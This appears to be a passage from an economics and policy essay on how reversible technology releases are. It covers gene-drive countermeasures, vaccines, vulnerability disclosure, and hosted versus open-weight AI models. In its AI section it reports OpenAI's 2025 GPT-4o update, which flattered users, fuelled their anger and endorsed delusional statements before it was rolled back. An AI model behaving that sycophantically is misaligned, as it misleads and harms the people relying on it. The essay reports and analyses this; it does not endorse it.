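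The immunizing version cleared the drive at any release size, but it also eliminated the wild type. This version would eventually disappear too if insects with a less burdensome resistance gene arose and outbred its carriers.

### What the cage experiments restored

*Active Genetic Neutralizing Elements for Halting or Deleting Gene Drives* (Xu, Bulger and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of countermeasure built in fruit flies. An e-CHACR disables the drive's Cas9 gene, while an ERACR cuts out the whole drive and takes its place. Both use the drive's Cas9 instead of carrying their own, so they copy themselves only where an active drive is present.

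The researchers started three cages with equal numbers of flies carrying the drive and flies carrying an e-CHACR. Within nine or ten generations, every fly carried the e-CHACR, and every copy of the drive they tested had lost its Cas9 activity. The e-CHACR had halted the drive without deleting it, so disabled copies could remain in the flies' DNA.

In the ERACR cages, three quarters of the flies started with the drive and one quarter with the ERACR. The best ERACR completely replaced the drive in five or six generations and restored the function of the gene the drive had interrupted. A simpler one nearly eliminated the drive by the ninth generation.

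These cages were an easier test than the wild. The ERACR cages contained no wild-type flies, so the cycle in the 2017 model could not start. The best ERACR also restored the flies' normal body colour, which helped it spread because normal females prefer normal males. In single matings, ERACRs replaced the drive only about 31 per cent of the time. They often damaged the chromosome instead, usually in a way that would kill a male. About 1 per cent of outcomes were unintended recombinations, and a few of these hybrids could still copy themselves. Xu and colleagues concluded that a decision to release a drive should not depend on having such an element ready, because anyone worried about the first release would have more reason to worry about a second.

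Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues (2021), in *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, gave malaria mosquitoes a gene for a protein that blocks Cas9, which avoided cutting DNA again. Insects carrying both this "anti-drive" and a drive passed the drive to only about half of their offspring, instead of nearly all.

They then set up four cages of 600 mosquitoes each, in which half the insects carried a drive that makes females with two copies sterile. In two cages, a fifth of the mosquitoes were anti-drive males. The populations in the other two cages died out after six and eleven generations. Both populations with anti-drive males were alive when measurements ended after 16 generations, but on average 87 per cent of their mosquitoes still carried the drive. These two populations were laying only 27 and 43 per cent as many eggs as in the first generation.

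If the harm in the worked example were proportional to the lost eggs, this countermeasure would reduce L from 100 to between 57 and 73, still far above the 25 needed to justify release.

The team later built an anti-drive that burdened its carriers less. D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues tested it in populations of mixed ages (*Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions*, 2024). In a medium-sized cage, the drive had disappeared by day 180, while an untreated population collapsed after 274 days. In a large cage, the share of mosquitoes with the drive peaked at 56 per cent, then fell and varied between 5 and 20 per cent over the last 60 days. The researchers treated only one cage of each size and kept releasing anti-drive males until the experiment ended. In the wild, repeated releases would be a continuing cost, c.

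Whether these experiments count as successful reversals depends on the harm. If the danger is that a drive will wipe out a population, the anti-drive can prevent it without removing any copies of the drive. But even a perfect ERACR leaves some engineered DNA in wild animals, so it doesn't resolve objections to that DNA being there. The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020) notes that reversal may neither restore the wild type nor fully repair the ecological effects of the first drive. For instance, a mosquito population might recover after a predator that depended on it had already disappeared.

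The countermeasure can also be hard to reverse. Taxiarchi and colleagues point out that an anti-CRISPR gene that does little harm to its carriers could persist and block later drives. A country that used one to stop a faulty drive might also block a better drive against malaria.

A reversal element, or brake, may also fail to stop a drive that is spreading across a landscape, a problem that cage experiments cannot show. Girardin, Calvez and Débarre (2018), in *Catch me if you can*, modelled a brake following behind a spreading drive. They proved that the brake cannot eliminate a drive whose carriers keep more than half the fitness of wild insects, because the two go on spreading together. Drives meant to alter mosquitoes without weakening them would fall into this group. A drive that reduces its carriers' fitness more can die out along with the brake, if the brake itself barely harms its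 carriers.

They therefore recommended drives that spread only if people release enough carriers to pass a threshold. Such drives are easier to confine but still hard to reverse. *Modeling Medea gene-drive population replacement* (Qu, 2026) simulated one and found that removing it once established took substantially more effort than establishing it. Releasing both sexes sped up the removal considerably, but it would mean releasing female mosquitoes, which bite.

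More recent designs are meant to avoid the need for a countermeasure. *A self-eliminating allelic-drive reverses insecticide resistance in Drosophila* (2024) reports a fruit-fly drive that replaced a resistance gene with the natural, susceptible version and then disappeared. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) reports a drive that eliminated caged populations but needs repeated releases, because females that inherit it are sterile. The operator of this kind of drive pays each year to keep it going, and can stop the releases if the harm outweighs the benefit.

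Migration may then restore the original population. *Modelling Aedes albopictus management, incorporating immigration and bi-directional Wolbachia interactions* (2026) models mosquitoes carrying an introduced strain of Wolbachia, a bacterium used to suppress mosquito populations. In the model, once releases of these mosquitoes stopped, incoming wild mosquitoes returned the population to its natural state, and they did so faster when more arrived.

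### Vaccines and patches

People can also prepare a defence before the harm arrives. A vaccine leaves the virus in circulation, but its value is not simply proportional to the number of people who receive it. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share exceeds

1 − 1/R

If each case would infect R other people in a population with no immunity, the share who must be immune to prevent sustained spread is 67 per cent when R is 3 and 93 per cent when R is 15, which is typical of measles. Above this threshold, a vaccine also protects most people who haven't had it. Below it, outbreaks continue, so a programme that falls slightly short may leave much more harm than its coverage suggests.

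Vaccines have once achieved everything a recall would. Vaccination ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977, and governments could then stop vaccinating the public. Influenza is more typical. The virus keeps changing, so manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly and people need new doses.

Software patches raise the question of how long to wait before publishing a security flaw. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program that millions of people already use, the vendor cannot recall every copy but can write a patch. Publishing the flaw immediately would help attackers, but keeping it secret indefinitely would leave users exposed to anyone who found it independently. Researchers therefore usually tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and, if they do, allows 30 more for users to install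 it.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a planner who sets this period and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. They find that the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, because it doesn't bear all the harm to its customers. The planner should therefore shorten the period to push the vendor to work faster.

In an example with invented numbers, attackers who discover a flaw themselves do harm worth 0.1 a day while it is secret and unpatched. The vendor bears a fifth of that harm, and a faster patch costs more to produce.

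| Patch ready after | Vendor's expense | Harm to users | Total cost to society | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 | 3 | 17 | 14.6 |
| 60 days | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 90 days | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5.8 |

Society does best with a patch after 60 days, but the vendor would choose 90. Suppose publishing an unpatched flaw raises the harm to 1 a day. With a 60-day deadline, delivering the patch 30 days late would cost the vendor 11.2, so it delivers on time. A 30-day deadline would cost the vendor 14.6 to meet but only 12.6 to miss by 30 days, so the vendor misses it, and the total cost to society rises to 39.

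In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, giving vendors more time before a flaw is disclosed does not always produce a better patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records of reported flaws and found some evidence that disclosure speeds up patches.

A patch can also help attackers, because releasing it reveals that a flaw exists. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Installing the update takes effort, so some users may skip it and remain exposed to a flaw that is now public. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily find unknown flaws anyway.

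Temporary fixes can also protect users unevenly. Arora, Telang and Xu find that letting some users work around a flaw before the patch arrives can increase the total harm, because their workarounds make things worse for users who cannot do the same.

### Waiting in order to prepare

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, apply the idea of a countermeasure to AI in general. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how far it has already spread. They argue that controlling which systems companies develop and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses.

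In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) observes that reaching a new level of AI capability is very expensive at first but later becomes much cheaper. Often, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can be done on a laptop only a couple of years later. A permanent attempt to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists would therefore have to monitor more and more people, and would work less and less well.

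She calls the time between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to train the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, build new capabilities into defensive software, monitor disease, or prepare factories to produce vaccines quickly. Limited access controls and better forecasts of coming capabilities can lengthen the buffer.

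Having time to build a defence is a separate reason to wait from quasi-option value, because it can help even if nobody learns whether the technology is harmful. Suppose that in the worked example a defence takes the whole waiting period to build and, once ready, reduces the loss in the harmful case to 15, including its own cost. If the developer releases the technology first and it is harmful, the technology does an additional 40 of harm while people build the defence.

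| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, build the defence if harm appears | 34 |
| Wait without learning or preparing, then release and build the defence if harm appears | 29 |
| Wait and build the defence without learning, then release | 37 |
| Wait and learn, release only if harmless | 40 |

Preparing the defence makes waiting better than immediate release by 3, even though the developer has learned nothing. It also reduces how much finding out the truth adds to the value of waiting, from 20 in the original example to 3.

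Preparation matters most when someone else will release the technology at the end of the wait, whatever the developer decides. The developer then can't keep the technology out of use, even after learning that it is harmful. Waiting therefore has no quasi-option value, but defences prepared during the wait still work. Toner's argument is about roughly this situation.

Building the defence early means paying for it even if the technology proves harmless. In the example, this expense outweighs the advantage of waiting if the defence costs more than 3.75 to build.

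A more serious objection is that the defence may not be ready in time. If the technology will be released at the end of the wait whether or not the defence is finished, preparing is better than immediate release only if the defence has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of being finished by then. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive together, and that somebody may suddenly find a way to make AI models already in circulation much more dangerous. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have far less experience of adapting to that kind of threat.

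Uneven coverage also weakens the case for this kind of delay. If the defence reaches only half the people at risk, having it ready prevents 20 of the 40 in early harm. That saves 4 on average, less than the 5 people would gain from having the technology during the wait. A published defence that shows attackers where to strike saves even less.

Controls that create the delay may themselves be a burden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Those efforts were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. If the burden of controlling a technology with no such bottleneck exceeded 3 in the example, releasing it now would again be better than waiting to prepare.

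A countermeasure therefore weakens the case for waiting when it is ready at release, reaches most of the people at risk and remains affordable for as long as the technology is in use. A countermeasure that still has to be built can justify a delay, but only if someone is building it and having it ready would prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits lost during the delay. In the example, the harm prevented must exceed 25, which is also the break-even reversal cost. Once the countermeasure is ready, this reason to wait is gone, even if nobody yet knows whether the technology is harmful.

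## How reversible is the release of an AI model?

A developer can release an AI model in two main ways, but can take it back only if no one else holds the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers a question. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and code private, though people often call these models open source.

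### What a developer can take back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that once a model's weights are public, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. The table draws on this report and on *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

| Aim | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
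|---|---|---|
| Stop new users | The developer closes access | Websites can remove the files, but others may repost them |
| Stop existing users | The developer closes access | Nobody can reach the copies people hold |
| Correct a fault | One change reaches every user | Users may ignore a corrected version |
| Notice misuse | The developer can monitor requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Undo harm already done | Not possible | Not possible |

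A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model later, but cannot withdraw weights that are already public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer of a hosted model is therefore in the position of the owner of Arrow and Fisher's redwood forest, except that most people can use the model while the developer waits, whereas the forest's owner had to forgo the timber. Users lose only the benefits that depend on having the weights. Among these, Bengio and colleagues mention keeping sensitive data on one's own machines, adapting a model to a minority language, and letting independent researchers study it.

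Suppose that, in the worked example, hosted access provides 4 of the 5 units of benefit that people would gain during the wait, and that the developer can shut it down at a loss of 10. Hosting the model first and publishing the weights only if it proves harmless is then worth 42, compared with 40 for withholding it altogether and 25 for publishing at once. This assumes that hosted use reveals the harm. It may not if the danger comes from people modifying the model, which they can do far more freely once they have the weights.

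A developer can quickly reverse a change to a hosted model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, a model people used through its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the next day that the change was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. The reversal caused little disruption partly because a tested replacement was ready, so users kept most of what they valued. A user who depends on one particular model may lose more.

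The rollback could not undo what had happened in those few days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the updated model had endorsed harmful and delusional statements. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's about 500 million active users had acted on a harmful reply before the rollback, that would have been 5,000 people. Such harm belongs in k, and it builds up quickly with so many users.

Governments can also order a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The withdrawal affected Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5 according to the Brennan Center (2026). *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) attributes the decision to security fears, but a commentator in Transformer's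 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was pursuing a feud with Anthropic. As with StarLink maize, a withdrawal can be more likely than harm, because regulators may act on suspicion or for reasons of their own.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, so the government's decision was reversible too. Being able to reverse a withdrawal matters when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier example, a worrying study put the chance of harm at one half, and it was better to leave the technology in use for another year than to withdraw it for good. Suppose instead that the developer can switch a model off at a cost of 2 and restore it if it proves harmless. A year's suspension is then worth 23, minus half of what users of a harmless model would lose in that year. Leaving the model on is worth 21.5, so suspending it at once is better if those users would lose less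 than 3. A regulator who can only withdraw a product permanently has more reason to hesitate before doing so.

Users also keep what they learned from a hosted model after it is switched off, including any answers that explain how to do something dangerous. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a competitor may be able to distil a hosted model, which means training another model to imitate its answers. That second model would keep working after the original was switched off.

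Hosted access is reversible only as long as the weights stay secret. If someone stole and published them, the hosted model would become an open-weight one, and the developer could no longer switch it off. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights up to December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements would take years.

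### Copies that nobody can recall

In August 2025, less than four months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had discovered a serious fault in the model, it could have published a corrected version and asked websites to delete the old one, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

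Removing a model from the main websites is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to Bengio and colleagues, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere or may have kept one. The reversal success probability s therefore depends on who would do the harm. With a loss of 100 and an attempt cost of 10, release is better than waiting only if reversal stops more than 85 per cent of the harm. If determined people would cause more than 15 per cent of it, removing the model from websites is not enough, even if that stops everybody else.

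Licences add little control once a model's weights are released. A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but has to discover a breach and then enforce the terms, possibly in another country. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

If a developer decides that a published model is unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues say that responsibility must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". These are suppression by websites and the companies that run the model, and countermeasures by the people who defend against its misuse. The developer controls neither, so Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a hosted model with the same abilities. This is consistent with the theory, since in the worked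 example the probability of harm that justified waiting was ten times lower for an irreversible release than for one that could be undone at a cost of 10.

### What takes the place of recall

Because a recall is impossible, developers of open-weight models have to reduce the danger before they publish. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, make the finished model resist harmful modification, and test what it could do if misused. These measures cost money even if the model would have been harmless, whereas a recall costs money only when one is needed. If the release is irreversible, the measures must also cut the expected harm by more than 75 per cent before release becomes better than waiting, like the free countermeasure in the worked example.

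Filtering the training data has the best record so far, because nobody can bring back an ability that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the data can protect a model against malicious modification ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

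Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best against knowledge of a whole scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It works less well against narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as producing abusive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove an ability closely tied to a useful one, as hacking is to defending against hackers.

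Filtering can fail even in biology. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest that the details of the method matter. Even when filtering works, it may remove only part of the danger. Suppose a new model would score 90 per cent on a hacking test without filtering and 80 per cent with it, while the previous model scored 30 per cent. Filtering then removes only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. If harm rises roughly with the score, this is far less than a 75 per cent reduction, though a test score is not a measure of harm, and the lost points may include some of the most dangerous skills.

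Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. Casper and colleagues describe a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when it was given a relevant text. They note that nobody has compared such a model with one that has this knowledge on complex real tasks, so it is unclear how much protection the lack of knowledge gives.

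Resistance to tampering is less advanced. Researchers have tried many ways of training models to resist harmful changes, but outside testers usually find these defences much weaker than their inventors report. The defences that hold up best tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent tampering altogether, and propose making it burdensome instead. They say it is not yet clear whether developers can make it burdensome enough to deter anyone.

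Testing before release matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer who discovers harm after releasing the weights can no longer act on it. The developer must also judge the model by what a skilled person could turn it into, which may differ greatly from how it behaves at release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and reported that even versions it had modified for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a result is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

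Few developers report this kind of work. Casper and colleagues examined the documents published with ten widely downloaded language models and six image and video generators. The documents for eight of the sixteen models mentioned filtering training data for safety, and only those for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have taken precautions without describing them.

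The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern prediction. Researchers do not know when a model will develop a dangerous ability from harmless data, which modifications a test must cover to find the worst case, or how to test the thousands of altered versions that people upload. Other problems concern what happens after release. Developers would like to trace which models descend from theirs, but identifying marks may not survive common changes to the weights. Tracing could show how far a model had spread and so improve estimates of k and s for later releases, but it would not reverse the release.

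A developer that releases a model in stages can still reverse the release during the early stages. Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave selected security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The stages help only if they last long enough for developers to learn something from them. Commey notes that Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after opening hosted access. OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing GPT-2 in 2019 and publishing its largest version.

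### When others can get a substitute

Even if a developer withholds an AI model, some of the people who would misuse it could steal a similar one, build one or download one from a rival developer. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that the developer's choice decides whether they get the technology. Commey's model of open-weight release accounts for it by including how long withholding an AI model delays each group of users.

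Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can obtain a substitute even if the developer withholds the model. So can defenders, a scattered group that includes the volunteers who maintain widely used software, but they may take longer. Opportunistic misusers have few other routes and depend mostly on easy public access. The developer has four policies to choose from:

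- Controlled access: the model stays hosted, or only approved users can get it.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes at once, with protections that sophisticated adversaries can remove but that deter many casual misusers.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes at once with few protections.

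Commey adds up the present value of each policy's yearly benefits and harm, then adds a one-time loss for the harm expected because nobody can recall the weights. In the baseline, this loss is 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted weights, in arbitrary units. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Nobody in the model learns anything or changes course, so quasi-option value is not calculated. An analyst who thinks the option to reverse is valuable has to include the loss of that option in the one-time figure.

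The speed at which a group finds a substitute is its substitution rate, λ. If λ is 0.95 a year, as Commey assumes for sophisticated adversaries, they need about 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and need about 1.43 years. Withholding the model then gives adversaries a head start over defenders. It does still delay them. With a discount rate ρ, the share of a group's access that withholding removes, in present value, is

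ρ / (λ + ρ)

Commey uses a discount rate of 35 per cent, so withholding removes 27 per cent of adversaries' access and 33 per cent of defenders'. If adversaries needed only three months to gain access without the release, withholding would remove 8 per cent of their access. The high discount rate makes delay look more useful than it would to a patient planner. At 4 per cent, the rate used earlier for lasting damage, withholding would remove only 4 per cent of the access of adversaries who need about a year.

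A defender-first window is a deliberate, selective version of the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. Commey's condition for a useful head start is that the selected defenders finish putting their protection in place before two other events: adversaries obtaining a substitute and the public release. If defenders work at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

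μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline case, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders needed two years and adversaries needed three months, the same window would succeed only 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would hardly help, because adversaries would still usually finish before defenders.

The table gives the results for the baseline and for 2,048 settings in which Commey varied 13 inputs together. The last column gives the results when the inputs vary over wider ranges.

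| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy in | Best policy in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The defender-first window is the best option at baseline, by a small margin. Its length is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation. The percentages depend on which settings the analyst considers, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7 per cent of settings, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ranges.

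Opportunistic misuse has a particularly strong effect. Controlled access wins in 2.5 per cent of settings where such misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent where it is in the highest. The speed of adversaries matters less, with controlled access's share falling from 25.3 per cent where they are slowest to 12.9 per cent where they are fastest. The size of the benefits from wider access matters more than their speed, and the share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits grow.

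The ranges also cap the loss from an irreversible release. By Commey's formulas, with everything else at baseline, controlled access becomes the best policy only if the one-time loss from safeguarded weights exceeds about 1.16, which is three times the baseline figure. The widest range stops at 0.90. Someone who fears a catastrophe from open weights would assume a larger loss and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same model.

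The figures below show how much a substitute reduces the value of withholding. They come from the same formulas, with a maximum window of two years and every input except the adversaries' speed at baseline.

| Average time until adversaries have a substitute | Controlled access | Best defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.50 | −0.80 | −1.11 |
| 10 years | −0.77 | −0.84 | −1.11 |
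| 5 years | −0.95 | −0.88 | −1.11 |
| About 1 year (baseline) | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| 6 months | −1.66 | −1.11 (no window) | −1.11 |

Controlled access is best if adversaries would need more than about seven years to find a substitute for the model. If they would need less than about three, it is worse than even publishing safeguarded weights immediately. Open release has the same value in every row because adversaries get the model immediately, regardless of when they could have found a substitute. Withholding the model becomes worse the sooner they could find one, because defenders still go without the model but are protected from less harm.

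If an adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model no longer affects what that adversary can do. Publishing safeguarded weights is then better if the extra yearly benefits, including the harm that defenders prevent, exceed the extra yearly harm from opportunistic misuse plus ρ times the one-time loss. At baseline, people gain an extra 0.26 a year from publication, opportunistic misuse does an extra 0.21 of harm a year, and the one-time loss is equivalent to 0.13 a year. Publication is therefore better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 of harm a year.

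It is uncertain how soon real adversaries could find a substitute. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so many people who could download the model could not run it. A substitute may also match the model it replaces at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them.

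In the worked example where the developer cannot reverse a release, let c be the chance that somebody else will publish an equivalent substitute at the end of the wait, whatever the developer does. Withholding a harmful technology prevents the loss of 100 only if no substitute appears. Waiting is therefore worth 40 − 20c instead of 40, and its quasi-option value falls from 20 to 20(1 − c). Publishing at once is still worth 25, so waiting is better as long as c is below 75 per cent.

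A substitute also makes the option to reverse less valuable, because it has the same effect as a failed recall. The value of hosting the model first, with a reversal cost of 10, falls from 42 to 42 − 20c. If c is 50 per cent, hosting is worth 32, waiting 30 and publishing the weights 25. Publishing would then be best only if having the weights gave people more than 7 in benefits not already counted.

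This calculation treats c as fixed, but developers jointly determine it. Each model they publish is a substitute for the next one that a developer considers withholding. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own. If several developers publish because they expect the others to, each may be right that withholding its own model would achieve little, although withholding all of them might have prevented most of the harm.

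## What makes a release easier or harder to undo?

Developers can influence the reversal cost, k, before they release a technology. For example, hosting an AI model keeps k lower than publishing its weights would. The cost also keeps changing after release as people come to rely on the technology. The worked example has so far treated k as fixed, just as Acemoglu and Lensman gave the planner a fixed chance of being stuck with a new technology.

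### Scale and the fixed cost of restoration

Zhao and Zilberman (1999), in *Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development*, study projects that may do more harm than good and then need costly restoration. They show that the developer in effect chooses how irreversible a project will be, for example by setting its scale, which affects both the cost of restoration and whether it is worth doing.

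In an example with invented numbers, clearing the first hectare of a forest brings a benefit of 6.4, and each further hectare brings 0.05 less than the one before. Clearing has a 50 per cent chance of turning out mildly harmful, with a loss of 4 a hectare, and a 20 per cent chance of turning out severely harmful, with a loss of 20 a hectare. Restoring the forest prevents the loss, but it costs 2 a hectare plus a fixed cost for bringing in staff and equipment.

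| Fixed cost of restoration | Hectares cleared | When the developer restores | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | After any harm | 180 |
| 400 | 80 | Only after severe harm | 80 |
| 1,000 | 8 | Never | 2 |

The fixed cost of restoration is the same however much land the developer clears, but it affects how much they clear as well as whether they restore it. At a fixed cost of 400, restoring land after mild harm is no longer worthwhile. Each cleared hectare then loses 4 under mild harm instead of costing 2 to restore, so the developer clears fewer hectares. If harm could take any value instead of just two, the area cleared would fall gradually as the fixed cost rose, not in steps. Zhao and Zilberman find such continuous effects on both development and restoration.

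In the last row, the forest is physically as easy to restore as before, but nobody will spend 1,000 to restore eight hectares. A small release can therefore be harder to reverse in practice than a large one. A manufacturer might recall a million faulty heaters but not a thousand, if organising a recall costs about the same either way.

*Restoring natural resources with destination-driven costs* (1998), co-written by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, describes a similar pattern, in which the cost of restoration depends mainly on the quality people want to reach. For example, if replacing the sand on a beach costs 50 however much oil has washed up, the owner would leave a spill that does 30 in harm but clean up one that does 80. The beach would end up cleaner after the worse spill.

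### What cheaper reversal is worth

Developers can also pay in advance to make reversal cheaper, for instance by keeping a record of every buyer or maintaining the product that the new one replaces. Suppose this lowers k from 40 to 10 in the worked example. Releasing is then worth 43 instead of 37, before subtracting the payment. A developer who couldn't lower k would wait, which is worth 40, so the most it is worth paying is 3.

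This limit depends on the probability of harm. Below 12.5 per cent, the developer would release even with k at 40. Preparation then saves 30 only if the technology is harmful, so the limit is 30 times the probability. Above 12.5 per cent, the developer would wait if k stayed at 40, and the limit falls as harm becomes more likely. It reaches zero at 50 per cent, where waiting is as good as release even with k at 10. Preparation is worth most, 3.75, at a probability of 12.5 per cent. A developer is unlikely to need it when the risk is very low, and should not release at all when the risk is very high.

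### Control is easiest when least is known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

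Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later the harms were obvious, but change was difficult because other technologies had come to depend on the car. A city with suburbs built around driving cannot give up cars without changing where people live and work.

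In the worked example, the same process raises k while the developer is still learning whether the technology is harmful. Suppose k starts at 10 and grows by 20 per cent a year as users adapt their work to the technology. It passes the break-even value of 25 just after five years, or in under three years if it grows by 40 per cent a year. A reversal cost estimated on the day of release is therefore too low for any harm that takes years to appear.

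Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars.

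The objection is sound if people know nothing at all, but a rough estimate may be enough. In the worked example, giving up as much as 2 to lower k from 40 to 10 is worthwhile at any probability of harm between 7 and 30 per cent. Croy himself thinks that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and reliable prediction. He recommends that at least some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct.

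### Users who want the product back

Users can make a release harder to withdraw by organising against its removal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. There was no transition period, so users lost the old models as soon as they received the new one (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, amid subscription cancellations, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users (Ticong, 2025).

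OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so its reversal does not show that it would have backed down if it had removed the model over a serious harm. A feature that makes a product harmful may also make users reluctant to give it up. After the rollback in April 2025, users had a version they already knew, but the replacement in August lacked the old model's style, which many users missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as people-pleasing, a tendency OpenAI's critics had attacked in April.

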